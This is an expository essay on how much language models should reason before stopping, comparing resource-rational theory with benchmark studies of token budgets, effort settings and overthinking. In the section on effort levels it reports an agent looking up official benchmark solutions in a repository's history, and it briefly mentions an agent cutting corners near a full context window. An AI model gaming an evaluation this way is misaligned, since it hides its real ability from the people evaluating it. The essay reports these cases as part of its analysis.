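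A short answer isn't enough to show that a language model is a cognitive miser, even if the model was trained with a length penalty. People who avoid the 4-back memory task will do it for enough money, so experimenters can measure their reluctance. Nobody has made a comparable measurement in a model, which would mean showing that it holds back on a problem it can solve and holds back less as the stakes rise. GPT-4o's short essay doesn't qualify, since a firmer request was enough to get the missing 662 words. The model's brevity looks more like a habit learned in training, which doesn't imply that it is averse to writing at length.

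## When is it efficient to stop thinking, and how close do models come?

A model's tendency to write long or short reasoning traces does not by itself show whether it stops thinking at the right point. Judging that requires a standard for how much thinking a problem warrants. Economists, computer scientists and psychologists have been working on such a standard since the 1950s, and several groups have recently measured language models against it.

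### The value of one more step

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a sensible way of deciding has to suit the limits of the mind that uses it. He thought it rational to take the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one, a strategy he called satisficing (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020, *Resource-rational analysis*). A homeowner who will accept any offer above $300,000 can stop at the first such offer without guessing what later buyers would pay. Satisficing doesn't specify how to set the threshold, though. If the homeowner sets it too low, she loses money, and if she sets it too high, she may wait for months.

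In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed comparing what a step of thinking is worth with what it costs. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) sets out their idea in terms of beliefs. A thinker with beliefs *b* can choose among several actions *a*, each with an expected benefit *U*. A step of thinking *c* would change the beliefs to *b*′. The value of computation is

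VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[max *U*(*a* | *b*′)] − max *U*(*a* | *b*) − cost(*c*),

where E is the average over the beliefs the step might lead to. It is the expected benefit after one more step, minus the benefit of acting now, minus the cost of the step. The thinker should keep taking the step with the highest value, and stop and act when no step has a positive value.

Suppose a student thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the ball costs 10 cents and a 40 percent chance that it costs 5, and she earns one point for the right answer. Answering now is worth 0.6 points. A quick subtraction would raise that to 1 point, so she should check if the effort matters less to her than 0.4 points. A student who is 99 percent sure of 10 cents expects to gain only 0.01 points from the same check, so she may reasonably skip it, and her mistake is overconfidence rather than laziness.

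As this example suggests, the value of a step depends on what the thinker knows before taking it. Wang points out that work can therefore be worthwhile even if it fails. A person and a model could also expect the same improvement from another step but value the step differently, because the person weighs the improvement against their own time and effort.

A thinker that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, each token subtracts 0.001 points, and a problem needs 400 tokens of work, the first 100 of which do nothing on their own to improve the chance of a right answer. A thinker that looks only 100 tokens ahead expects to lose 0.1 points, so it never starts. Yet all 400 tokens might raise the chance from 0 to 0.8, for a penalty of 0.4 points. *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids this problem with a fuller version of Russell and Wefald's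 definition, which counts the improvement from taking a step and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the penalty for all the steps.

In 2013, Amitai Shenhav and colleagues applied similar reasoning to cognitive control, the mental effort people use to override habits, as in the Stroop task. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, their theory aims to explain whether, where and how much control people exert. The benefit of control depends on the size of the reward and on efficacy, which is how much trying harder improves the chance of getting it. If effort raises the chance of winning $1 from 0.5 to 0.9, it is worth up to 40 cents. If the experimenter hands out the prize at random, effort is worth nothing, however big the prize. In the two studies in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, people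 performed best when they expected both reward and efficacy to be high. The theory also fits the finding that people hold back when a task is impossible, because efficacy is then zero.

Lieder and Griffiths bring these ideas together under the name resource rationality, the best use of limited computation. They borrow a definition from AI, in which a program is bounded-optimal for a particular machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. This standard doesn't assume unlimited thinking, so any machine can meet it. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) uses the same idea to explain why people look error-prone to psychologists but impressively efficient to computer scientists. Both impressions come from people having to do a lot with limited computation.

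Calculating the value of every step would itself take time. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese) studies how to divide a fixed supply of resources between deciding how to solve a problem and carrying out the solution. A sensible thinker therefore relies mostly on learned habits and signals that take little effort to use. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a model of memory in which the feeling of almost knowing a name is such a signal. People keep searching while the feeling makes success seem likely, and give up when it fades.

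### Three problems and 900 tokens

For a language model, one can work out the efficient amount of thinking from its chance of solving each problem with different numbers of tokens. Suppose a model faces three problems with these chances:

| | 100 tokens | 400 tokens | 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Problem B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Problem C | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

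The model has 900 tokens for all three. An equal split gives each problem 300 tokens, enough only for the 100-token level, so the model can expect 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 1.25 solutions. Putting 800 tokens into the hardest problem and 100 into the easiest is worse, at 0.25 + 0.90 = 1.15. The best division is 100 tokens for A and 400 each for B and C, which yields

0.90 + 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.90.

Unused tokens are worth nothing here, so it makes sense to spend 400 of them on a one-in-five chance of solving C. Now suppose that the model can use as many tokens as it likes, but each one costs 0.001 of the value of a correct answer. Subtracting the cost from the chance of success gives the net benefit:

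| | Skip | 100 tokens | 400 tokens | 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 0 | **0.80** | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Problem B | 0 | 0.20 | **0.40** | 0.00 |
| Problem C | **0** | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.55 |

The model should stop early on A, continue on B and skip C. The extra 300 tokens carry a penalty of 0.30. They add only 0.05 on A but 0.50 on B. As problems get harder, the efficient amount of effort rises and then drops to nothing. A model that wrote more on harder problems would write the most on C, where its tokens help least.

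A limited token budget has the same effect as a price per token. At a price of 0.0003 per token instead of 0.001, the best choices would be 100 tokens for A and 400 each for B and C, which is also the best way to spend a budget of 900. Economists call this a shadow price. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use one in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* to divide tokens among hundreds of questions. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answer each problem in a set of competition maths problems 50 times, and grouped the answers by length. Very short answers almost always failed. The success rate rose steeply after a certain length, and then extra length added little or even lowered it.

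With curves like these, the efficient rule is to spend tokens on a problem until the gain from the next one falls to the shadow price, and to skip the problem if the total gain is less than the number of tokens times that price. Comparing totals avoids rejecting a problem just because its first tokens bring little gain. Wan and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict from a question's text how many tokens it needs, and used the rule to set a limit for each question. When tokens were scarce, this raised accuracy to up to three times what an equal split achieved.

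Their curves compare answers whose lengths the model chose. Models tend to write more when they are stuck, so some of the apparent harm from length may come from difficulty. Wang proposes a cleaner experiment that gives the same model the same problem with randomly chosen token budgets and measures how its chance of success changes.

### Six problems on one budget

In Wan and colleagues' method, software outside the model decides how many tokens each question gets. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can divide a budget themselves. Each contest had six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning: three easy, two medium and one hard. The models did not know how hard each problem was. The researchers first measured how much each model used without a limit, then allowed it 20 or 80 percent of that amount for the whole contest. The budget was in tokens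 when the model could only write, and in actions when it could run code.

They also gave each model every problem on its own, five times at each of five budget levels. This produces something close to the table of chances for A, B and C, so the researchers could calculate how the model should have divided its contest budget. With six problems and six options for each, including skipping it, there are 6⁶ = 46,656 divisions to compare. These are the average numbers of problems solved in mathematics without tools, on the 80 percent budget:

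| | The model's own division | Best division in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.94 | 5.08 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 4.32 | 5.06 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.72 | 3.72 |
| Hy-3 | 3.72 | 4.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.52 | 2.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.18 | 4.96 |

The best division of the budget in hindsight beat the model in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and version, and tied in the other. Without tools, the average gap was 1.16 problems out of six.

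The calculation exaggerates the gap because it uses hindsight. Suppose a model's true chance of solving a problem is 0.5 at all five budget levels. With only five attempts at each level, the highest of the five measured rates will average about 0.75 by luck alone. A search for the best division tends to pick these lucky results. The model in the contest also had to guess which problems it could solve, whereas the calculation started from the answers.

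The comparison with an equal split is even more generous. On the 80 percent budget without tools, an equal split beat three of the six models according to the abstract, though the results section names four. It counts a problem as solved if any of the 25 separate attempts was right and used no more than a sixth of the contest budget. Suppose each attempt has a one in ten chance of doing that. The chance that at least one of the 25 does is

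1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93,

so the equal split would get credit for a nearly certain solution that a single attempt would produce one time in ten. Even with this advantage, it failed to beat two of the models.

Better evidence comes from the order of the problems. Because the order was random, the first problem was on average no easier than the sixth, so an efficient model would have no reason to favour it. But without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, at both budgets. On the tight budget, the first problem took between 20.5 and 52.9 percent of a model's output, compared with an even share of 16.7 percent. The models allocated tokens by the order of the problems rather than by how much the tokens would help.

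Wang and colleagues also ran a test without hindsight. They gave three models tools and the tight budget, and made them try every problem once before returning to any. In programming all three improved, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro going from 2.60 to 4.10 problems solved. Results elsewhere were mixed. GLM-5.2 fell from 4.48 to 4.04 in mathematics, and Hy-3 fell from 1.22 to 0.48 in abstract reasoning. The researchers suggest that a first attempt is more informative in programming, where the agent can compile and test its code. A brief attempt at a maths problem may give little indication of whether more work would solve it.

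The models sometimes thought too long and sometimes stopped too early. Human annotators examined problems that a model missed but would have solved with the best division of the budget. On the tight budget, four of the six models missed these problems most often because they had spent too much on other problems. On the looser budget, four of the six missed them most often because they stopped partway through, though they could have solved them. These counts depend on the hindsight calculation and share its bias, but they do not suggest that models simply think too much.

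### Changing strategy when nothing has a price

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) argue in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that models use effort rationally even when nobody has trained them to save it. In their Variable Attribution Task, a model sees a series of trials, each showing which variables are on or off and what the outcome was. Two of the variables determine the outcome by a known logical rule, and the model has to find them. It can test one pair of variables at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and eliminate the pairs that each trial rules out.

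With 3 variables there are 3 pairs to test, but with 16 there are 120. The researchers gave 3,000 such problems to two DeepSeek models and two Qwen models, and had another language model label the strategy in each answer. On a sample, these labels matched human labels 86 percent of the time. With very few variables, the models mostly tested pairs. As the number of variables grew, they used elimination more often.

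The switch also depended on the rule. Suppose 8 of the 16 variables are on in a trial with a positive outcome. If the rule requires both variables to be on, only pairs among those 8 are still possible, so one trial cuts the list from 120 pairs to 8 × 7 / 2 = 28. If the rule requires exactly one to be on, 8 × 8 = 64 pairs remain. Elimination therefore works more slowly under the second rule, and the models used it less. The Qwen models hardly used it at all.

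Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges on its own as models reason at greater length. The models seem to respond to the structure of the problem, but a choice is resource-rational only if its benefit justifies the resources it uses, and the experiment didn't penalize resource use for either strategy. The researchers note that the two strategies need similar amounts of computation in the worst case. They argue that elimination is more demanding because the thinker has to keep a long list of possibilities in working memory. That is true of people, but a model can write the list down and read it back.

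Their explanation is also hard to prove wrong, because the researchers took elimination to be worthwhile when the models switched to it and not worthwhile when they didn't. The number of pairs and trials predicted the strategy only loosely, with a fit of 0.16, where 0 means no better than always guessing the average and 1 means perfect. The models might also have learned from human writing that people tackle long lists by elimination. Hu and colleagues suggest that longer traces on hard problems may reflect limits on how well a model keeps track of intermediate results, not a decision to work harder.

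Researchers could run a stronger test by making a model use each strategy on the same problems and recording its accuracy and token use. They could then see whether the model, when free to choose, picks the strategy with the better accuracy relative to the tokens used.

### What higher effort buys

Users usually pick an agent's effort setting before they know how hard the task is. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* measures the effect of this choice for eight models on four sets of tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For example, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost per task on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high effort. The agent queried the model about twice as often (28.4 times instead of 14.7), and the model had to process a longer history each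 time.

In the example with three problems, the extra effort should go to B, but the effort setting behaves more like a multiplier on A, B and C alike. Some of the extra effort may have been sensible, since nobody knows in advance which tasks a low setting will solve. It is harder to justify once the agent has a working solution. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, most of the extra checking Claude Sonnet 5 did at high effort went to work that was already right. The average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it solved at both the lowest and the highest setting, but only from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

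Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, though some of the gain did not come from better reasoning. The files for SWE-Bench Pro originally included the project's history, which could contain the official solution. GPT-5.6-sol looked up the solution in 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent.

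More effort sometimes coincided with worse results. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved five tasks at extra-high effort that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. The researchers ran each of these tasks only once per setting, and in a smaller study with four runs, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. A model can therefore fail a task at a higher setting that it solved at a lower one, but these results don't show that more effort makes success less likely.

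When models chose their own effort setting from the task description, the results were no better overall than when settings were assigned at random. It worked better to start every task at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if an outside check rejected the first answer. Compared with always using the highest setting, this cut the typical model's cost by 25.3 percent on a set of competition maths problems and by 41.5 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, with at least as many correct answers. In Russell and Wefald's terms, the low-effort attempt is a step of thinking worth taking because it shows whether a higher-effort step is worthwhile.

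This comparison favours the two-stage method because it allows two attempts at each task, while the highest setting allows one. If each attempt independently succeeded 80 percent of the time, two attempts would succeed 1 − 0.2² = 96 percent of the time, even with no gain in efficiency. The method also needs a reliable way to check answers, which many users do not have.

The efficient setting also depends on whose costs count. The researchers priced the user's waiting time at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage. For GPT-5.6-terra on Terminal-Bench, waiting made up more than 80 percent of the total cost at every setting they compared. Including it raised the saving from the two-stage method from 4.8 percent of the bill to 19.5 percent of the total cost.

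### How much of a trace is overthinking?

In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) tested how much reasoning is unnecessary by giving 14 reasoning models simple questions, such as "7+2" or the date 1,000 days from now. The models took 5 to 20 times as long when they reasoned as when they answered directly, with little or no gain in accuracy. On simple reasoning tasks, the accuracy gains from reasoning mostly disappeared in models with more than 4 to 8 billion parameters.

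The researchers then made the questions gradually harder. The table gives some of their results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, with the last column calculated from the others:

| | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Extra words | Points gained per 1,000 extra words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade word problems | 97.4% | 100.0% | 274 | 9 |
| GSM8K word problems | 74.8% | 91.5% | 904 | 19 |
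| Dates, easiest level | 95.9% | 99.4% | 190 | 19 |
| Dates, middle level | 32.2% | 52.5% | 2,176 | 9 |
| Dates, hardest level | 8.7% | 45.4% | 3,012 | 12 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is worthwhile only in a narrow middle range, between questions too easy to need it and questions beyond the model's ability. Their figures for this model do not clearly show such a range. Reasoning raised accuracy by 37 points on the hardest date questions, more than on the middle ones, and the gain per extra word was also slightly larger.

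They also describe about 80 percent of the extra computation on GSM8K as wasted. The model could already answer three quarters of the questions directly, so reasoning about them gained nothing. But a model can avoid this waste only to the extent that it can recognise those questions in advance. If it can't, it has to reason about every question to gain the extra 17 points.

Some researchers count every token after the first correct answer as overthinking, which is too strict because a model doesn't know that its first answer is correct and may have good reason to check it. Zhang and colleagues instead define overthinking as continuing after the gain in accuracy from further thinking has dropped below a threshold. This is close to Russell and Wefald's stopping rule, with the threshold setting how much gain is needed to justify more computation.

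To apply the definition, they divided each trace into stretches that each reached an answer, and made the model respond after each one. On the middle level of date questions, Qwen3-235B was right 63.3 percent of the time after eight stretches and 62.1 percent after nine. When it chose when to stop, it wrote more and was right only 52.9 percent of the time. The smaller Qwen3-32B was also most accurate after about eight stretches, but continuing to its own stopping point lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point.

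Eight could be identified as the best number only in hindsight, so the researchers also tried a rule that a model could follow without knowing the correct answers. It stopped the model once it had confirmed the same answer twice in a row, which cut both models' output by about half. Qwen3-235B's accuracy was 62.2 percent, still higher than when it chose its own stopping point, but Qwen3-32B's fell from 83.8 to 68.9 percent. Requiring three confirmations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 80.2 percent, with about 40 percent fewer words than usual. Repeated checking evidently helped the smaller model, even though it looks wasteful.

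### Training a model to budget

If models don't divide their effort well by themselves, developers could train them to. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* puts the value of computation directly into the reward. In the form that Oh and Gobet give, the reward for a reasoning trace is

log P(correct answer with the trace) − log P(correct answer without it) − *γ* × (number of tokens),

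where *γ* is the price of a token. Models trained on this reward learned to write shorter traces for easier problems and longer ones for harder problems.

Because it uses logarithms, this reward differs from the standard in the worked example. Suppose a trace raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.30 to 0.80, and another trace of the same length raises it from 0.05 to 0.20 on a harder problem. The first adds 0.50 expected solutions and the second only 0.15. But before subtracting the length penalty, the reward is log(0.80/0.30) ≈ 0.98 for the first and log(0.20/0.05) ≈ 1.39 for the second. The reward therefore favours effort on problems that the model will probably still get wrong.

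In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to share a token budget between problems. The model received three maths problems at once and had to answer them in order within 1,024 tokens. Before each answer, it predicted whether it would need fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or whether it should skip the problem. The researchers first trained it on examples in which problems it had failed on every attempt were labelled "skip". They then used reinforcement learning, giving a point for each correct answer whose length matched the prediction.

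On test papers that put the harder problems first, training raised the average score out of three from 0.49 to 1.12 with 1,024 tokens, and from 0.15 to 0.93 with 512. With 512 tokens, the trained model beat much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 0.49. The untrained model had used most of its tokens on the early problems, much like the models in R³-Bench, while the trained one kept more for the later ones.

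A good part of the gain comes from solving problems better, not from deciding better which ones to work on. Zhao and colleagues also trained the same model in two similar stages but rewarded only correct answers, without any predictions of length. With 1,024 tokens, this simpler method scored 1.19, slightly more than the full method's 1.12. The predictions helped when the budget was tighter than in training, where the full method scored 0.93 and the simpler one 0.68. With 4,096 tokens, enough that the budget should hardly matter, the full method still solved about 38 percent of the problems and the untrained model about 22 percent.

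The model's length predictions were right 87 to 92 percent of the time, but this may overstate how well it judged its own needs, because the reward also encouraged it to make its answers fit its predictions. Its decisions to skip were also final. It could not spend a few tokens on a problem before deciding whether to continue, although a short first attempt worked best for choosing an effort setting.

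## What would count as human-like efficiency in a model?

A model that has learned to divide a token budget well may still divide it quite differently from a person. The phrase "human-like efficiency" can therefore mean three things:

- Efficiency: the model gets good results for the resources it uses, by some stated standard.
- Human-like allocation: the model works more on the problems people work more on, and less on the others.
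- Shared reasons: the model's effort rises and falls because of the same things that make people's effort rise and fall.

A pocket calculator adds efficiently, but it doesn't allocate effort as people do, because it takes about as long over 7 + 2 as over 48,316 + 97,254. A model can allocate effort as people do and still be wasteful, because cross-item alignment doesn't measure the total number of tokens. A person and a machine can also allocate effort differently for the same reasons. If both stop when more thinking is no longer worth the effort, they will stop at different points when thinking takes them different amounts of effort.

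It is harder to tell whether a model that divides its effort as people do does so for the same reasons. Suppose a student spends three hours a week on chemistry and one on history because chemistry counts for more in her exams, and her flatmate copies her timetable. Their hours are the same, but if the school changes the exam weights, she will adjust hers and he won't. Most of the tests below similarly change something that matters to people and check whether the model's effort changes too.

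### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information: the problem it solves and why (computational), the procedure it follows (algorithmic), and the hardware it runs on (implementation). A shopkeeper with an abacus and another with a pencil compute the same total using different procedures and equipment. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) warns that a language model may likewise solve the same problem as people but use different representations or search strategies.

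Efficiency connects the levels of analysis, because how much thinking a problem deserves depends on the resources a step of thinking uses on the hardware in question. Models can allocate thinking as people do simply because both face similar problems. This is a computational-level explanation, and it is the one de Varda and colleagues give for their results. The claim that models and people allocate thinking this way for the same reasons is about the procedure. It requires something in the model to respond to the benefit of further thinking and the resources it would use, as something in people does.

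Any comparison also depends on what Shah and colleagues call a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which model output corresponds to which human measurement. One option is to treat the length of a trace as a response time. A model that closely matches people under one such assumption may not do so under another. Shah and colleagues recommend comparing each model with simpler ones. In Arthur's experiment, for example, a program that only counted the words in each question would have looked fairly human.

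Age differences are also a reason not to treat the average person as the only standard. Older adults gave up far more money than younger ones to avoid the 4-back, and a model could not match both groups at once.

### Limits that machines do not share

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Thomas Griffiths argues that much of what is distinctive about human intelligence comes from limits on time, computation and communication. People have one lifetime to learn in and one brain to learn with, and they can't copy their knowledge directly into someone else's head. Griffiths traces several human abilities to these limits, including learning quickly, breaking problems into parts, and building up a culture over generations.

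Language models either don't have these limits or have them in a different form. They train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A developer can add chips or run a thousand copies at once, and each new copy starts with everything the original learned in training. But models have other limits, such as the size of the context window and the need to produce tokens one after another.

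Even if people used their limited resources perfectly, the best way for a model to use its own would probably be different. So if a model divides its effort as people do, that doesn't show that the division suits the model.

### Seconds, tokens, money and joules

People take about 300 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the coloured-grid puzzles in de Varda's experiment. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses

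20 × 300 = 6,000 joules

in that time, which is a tiny fraction of a cent's worth of electricity. But the people who tested the puzzles received $5 for each one, plus a fee of $115 to $150 for turning up. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per puzzle and solved 52.9 percent of them. The model was cheaper in dollars, though its $1.90 probably bought far more than 6,000 joules.

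Time is a good measure of human effort because a person can do only one demanding thing at a time. The time a model takes depends on its chips, how many other users are waiting, and how many copies work in parallel. Token counts don't depend on the chips, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, and people don't produce tokens when they think. Money can measure the effort of both people and models, but the price of a token or an hour of work can change while the thinking stays the same. Energy is a poor measure of human effort because hard thinking uses only slightly more of it than daydreaming.

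### Stakes and competing tasks

People put more effort into a task when the reward is larger and they expect effort to help. The same task also seems to feel harder to them when they have something better to do. A similar experiment on a model would use problems where researchers already know its chance of success at each response length, then vary either the reward for a right answer or the penalty for each token.

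The three problems from the discussion of stopping show what to look for. When a right answer was worth one point and a token cost 0.001 points, the model did best to skip problem C, which it solves 20 percent of the time with 400 tokens and 25 percent with 800. If C were worth ten points instead, the net benefit would be

400 tokens: 10 × 0.20 − 0.40 = 1.6 points,
800 tokens: 10 × 0.25 − 0.80 = 1.7 points,

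so the model should now work longest on the problem it used to skip. Competing work has the opposite effect. If other tasks became valuable enough to double the cost of a token, 400 tokens on problem B would bring 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 points and 100 tokens would bring 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. The model should then stop after 100 tokens on B, where it used to spend 400.

The results so far are only loosely related. Promises of payment made no difference in *Artificial Effort*, but the models had no use for money and little room to do more. In R³-Bench, where the problems shared one budget, their order affected how the models divided it.

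A model might also pass such a test by treating "this question is worth ten points" as an instruction to write more. That would show that it allocates effort as people do, but not that it does so for the same reasons. The coding agent that cut corners when its context window seemed nearly full is closer to the evidence needed to show shared reasons, since nobody had asked it to be brief.

### A second task at the same time

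Holding digits in memory makes people worse at tasks that need deliberation and pushes their answers towards whatever seems believable. Similarly, people who read "The cocktail blended the bartender" sometimes take it to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail, and they do so more often under a heavy mental load. Psychologists call this rational inference, because the reader uses knowledge of the world to guess what the writer probably meant.

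Emura and Sugawara (2026) tested whether a second task has the same effect on language models as on people in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*. They scattered sums through the words of a sentence, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =", and asked a yes-or-no question about its meaning. The model read the sentence without sums, with sums to ignore, or with sums to solve first. Half of the sentences were plausible and half were not. If a second task makes a model rely on plausibility, its accuracy should fall more on the implausible sentences than on the plausible ones.

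The researchers discarded answers that followed a wrong sum, so a model could not do well by neglecting the arithmetic. Three of the seven models behaved as predicted. In four of the six kinds of sentence tested, GPT-4o did worse on implausible sentences when it had to solve the sums. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini showed the same pattern but still got nearly everything right. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally did worse when the text contained sums, whether or not they had to solve them, so for these models the presence of the sums seems to have mattered more than having to solve them.

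The three models that fitted the prediction also made mistakes that look human. GPT-4o, for example, often misread "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". Without the small words, this leaves *bartender, blend, cocktail*, which suggests the more plausible event of a bartender blending a cocktail. In dual-process terms, taking away a resource shifted the models' answers towards a particular default, which is one of the signs of deliberation.

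It is less clear what resource the second task took from the models. A person has to hold the sentence in mind while adding, but a model has the whole sentence in its input and can work on the sums and the question one after the other. A reasoning model can also write notes. Solving the sums also puts more text between the sentence and the answer. Replacing the sums with meaningless filler of the same length would test whether the extra text alone causes the shift.

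The human side of the comparison is weak. Emura and Sugawara recruited 33 people and kept 14 after applying the same criteria as for the models. These people answered correctly at the following rates:

| | Sentence alone | Sums to ignore | Sums to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Implausible | 92% | 84% | 75% |

With the second task, the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences grew from 2.5 points to 6.4. But accuracy on plausible sentences also fell by 13 points, so most of the harm affected both kinds of sentence. The 14 people gave at most 910 answers (14 × 65), or about 150 in each of the six conditions, so chance alone would typically change the gap by five or six points. Emura and Sugawara ran no significance test on these data and relied on earlier experiments as evidence for the human effect.

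### Practice that makes slow work fast

With enough practice, people immediately know what they used to work out step by step. Researchers call this amortization. People do most of the computation while learning, and very little each time they use what they learned.

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, studied a computation that people do easily, keeping track of which of two things is ahead. They showed seven models a series of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The task needs only one running total, which goes up by 1 for each A and down by 1 for each B. The sign of the final total gives the answer. For the series A, B, A, A, the total goes 1, 0, 1, 2, so A appeared more often. A typical series had 40 letters, 22 of one and 18 of the other.

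When the models had to answer directly, they scored no better than someone who calls every series 50–50, except in the two easiest conditions. The measure penalises confident mistakes. Xue and colleagues estimated how much the letter at each position influenced the answer. The last few letters had far too much influence and the middle ones very little. When the models could write a trace first, every position had almost equal influence and the answers improved.

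In the traces that Xue and colleagues examined, the models recounted the letters, sometimes twice. Traces got much longer as the number of letters grew, and only slightly shorter as one letter's lead became clearer. A model therefore does the full count on every trial, however many series it has already seen.

To test whether experience helps, they then had the models play ten games in one conversation, answering directly and learning after each game whether they had been right. The models became more confident but less accurate, and relied even more on the latest letters.

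Despite this result, models may still be able to turn slow work into fast work. A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, whereas practice changes a person's brain, so practice is more fairly compared to further training. Ten games would be little practice for learning a new skill, and the feedback never showed how to count. The models were also fairly small, and Xue and colleagues tested no people. They mention a commercial model that keeps a running count of characters to predict where a line will break, so a network can count without writing the count out when its training makes that useful.

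It would be closer to human practice to train a model on its own successful traces, or on the answers they led to, until it can count without writing. Xue and colleagues suggest comparing the model before and after such training, including on how well it answers directly, how evenly it weighs the letters and how it does on series longer than any it trained on. The longer series matter because a model could learn a trick that works only at familiar lengths. OLMo-3's immediate reading of "some" changed after such training, which is encouraging, but what works for interpreting a word may not work for a computation with many steps.

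Whether such training is efficient depends on how often the model needs the computation. If a recount takes 500 tokens and the training costs as much as 50 million tokens, the training pays for itself after

50,000,000 / 500 = 100,000 counts.

Few people will ever count that many series of letters. A developer might reach that number quickly, because every copy of the model benefits from the same training, while a person's practice helps only that person. Models don't share this human limit on communication, so it can be worth making far more of their slow work automatic than it would be for any one person.

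### Counting moves against people

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the coloured-grid puzzle tests, scores models against human efficiency. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026), consists of 135 small games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent player might save, but it measures efficiency only by the number of actions the player takes, so reasoning between moves doesn't count.

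Each game has several levels. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official formula for a level that people typically finish in *h* actions and the model finishes in *a*:

score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

If people need 40 actions to finish a level, a model that also takes 40 scores 1, and one that takes 80 scores 0.25. A model that takes 20 would score 4, but scores are capped at 1.15. A model that doesn't finish the level scores 0.

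The human figures come from 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who saw each game only once. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation first used the second-best player on each level as its standard, but switched to the median player because the first standard let lucky early choices set the target.

This median covers only people who finished the level, so the standard is higher than it sounds. The foundation says that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two people solved each one. Across the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. The forum user momom2 complains in *momom2's shortform* that people score 100 percent by definition under such a rule, and that the cap hides performance far above the human level.

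Participants earned about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved, but nothing extra for solving it in few actions. Pressing a few keys to see what happens takes more actions but less thought, which is a sensible trade when extra actions don't reduce pay. The human baseline therefore comes from people who had no financial reason to limit the number of actions they took, which is what the test measures.

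In March the best models scored below 1 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports that this model took fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Its score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The foundation's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while an adapter from the model's developer also preserves its earlier reasoning. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the December scores for the two newer models in this table:

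| | Standard harness | Developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard harness, 81.2 percent.

GPT-6 Astra's runs also show how far measures of efficiency can diverge. On the standard harness, raising the effort setting from medium to maximum raised the score from 38.6 to 62.7 percent and reduced the cost from $48,090 to $26,098, because more reasoning before each move led to fewer moves and so fewer calls to the model. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens and took about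 73 percent less time.

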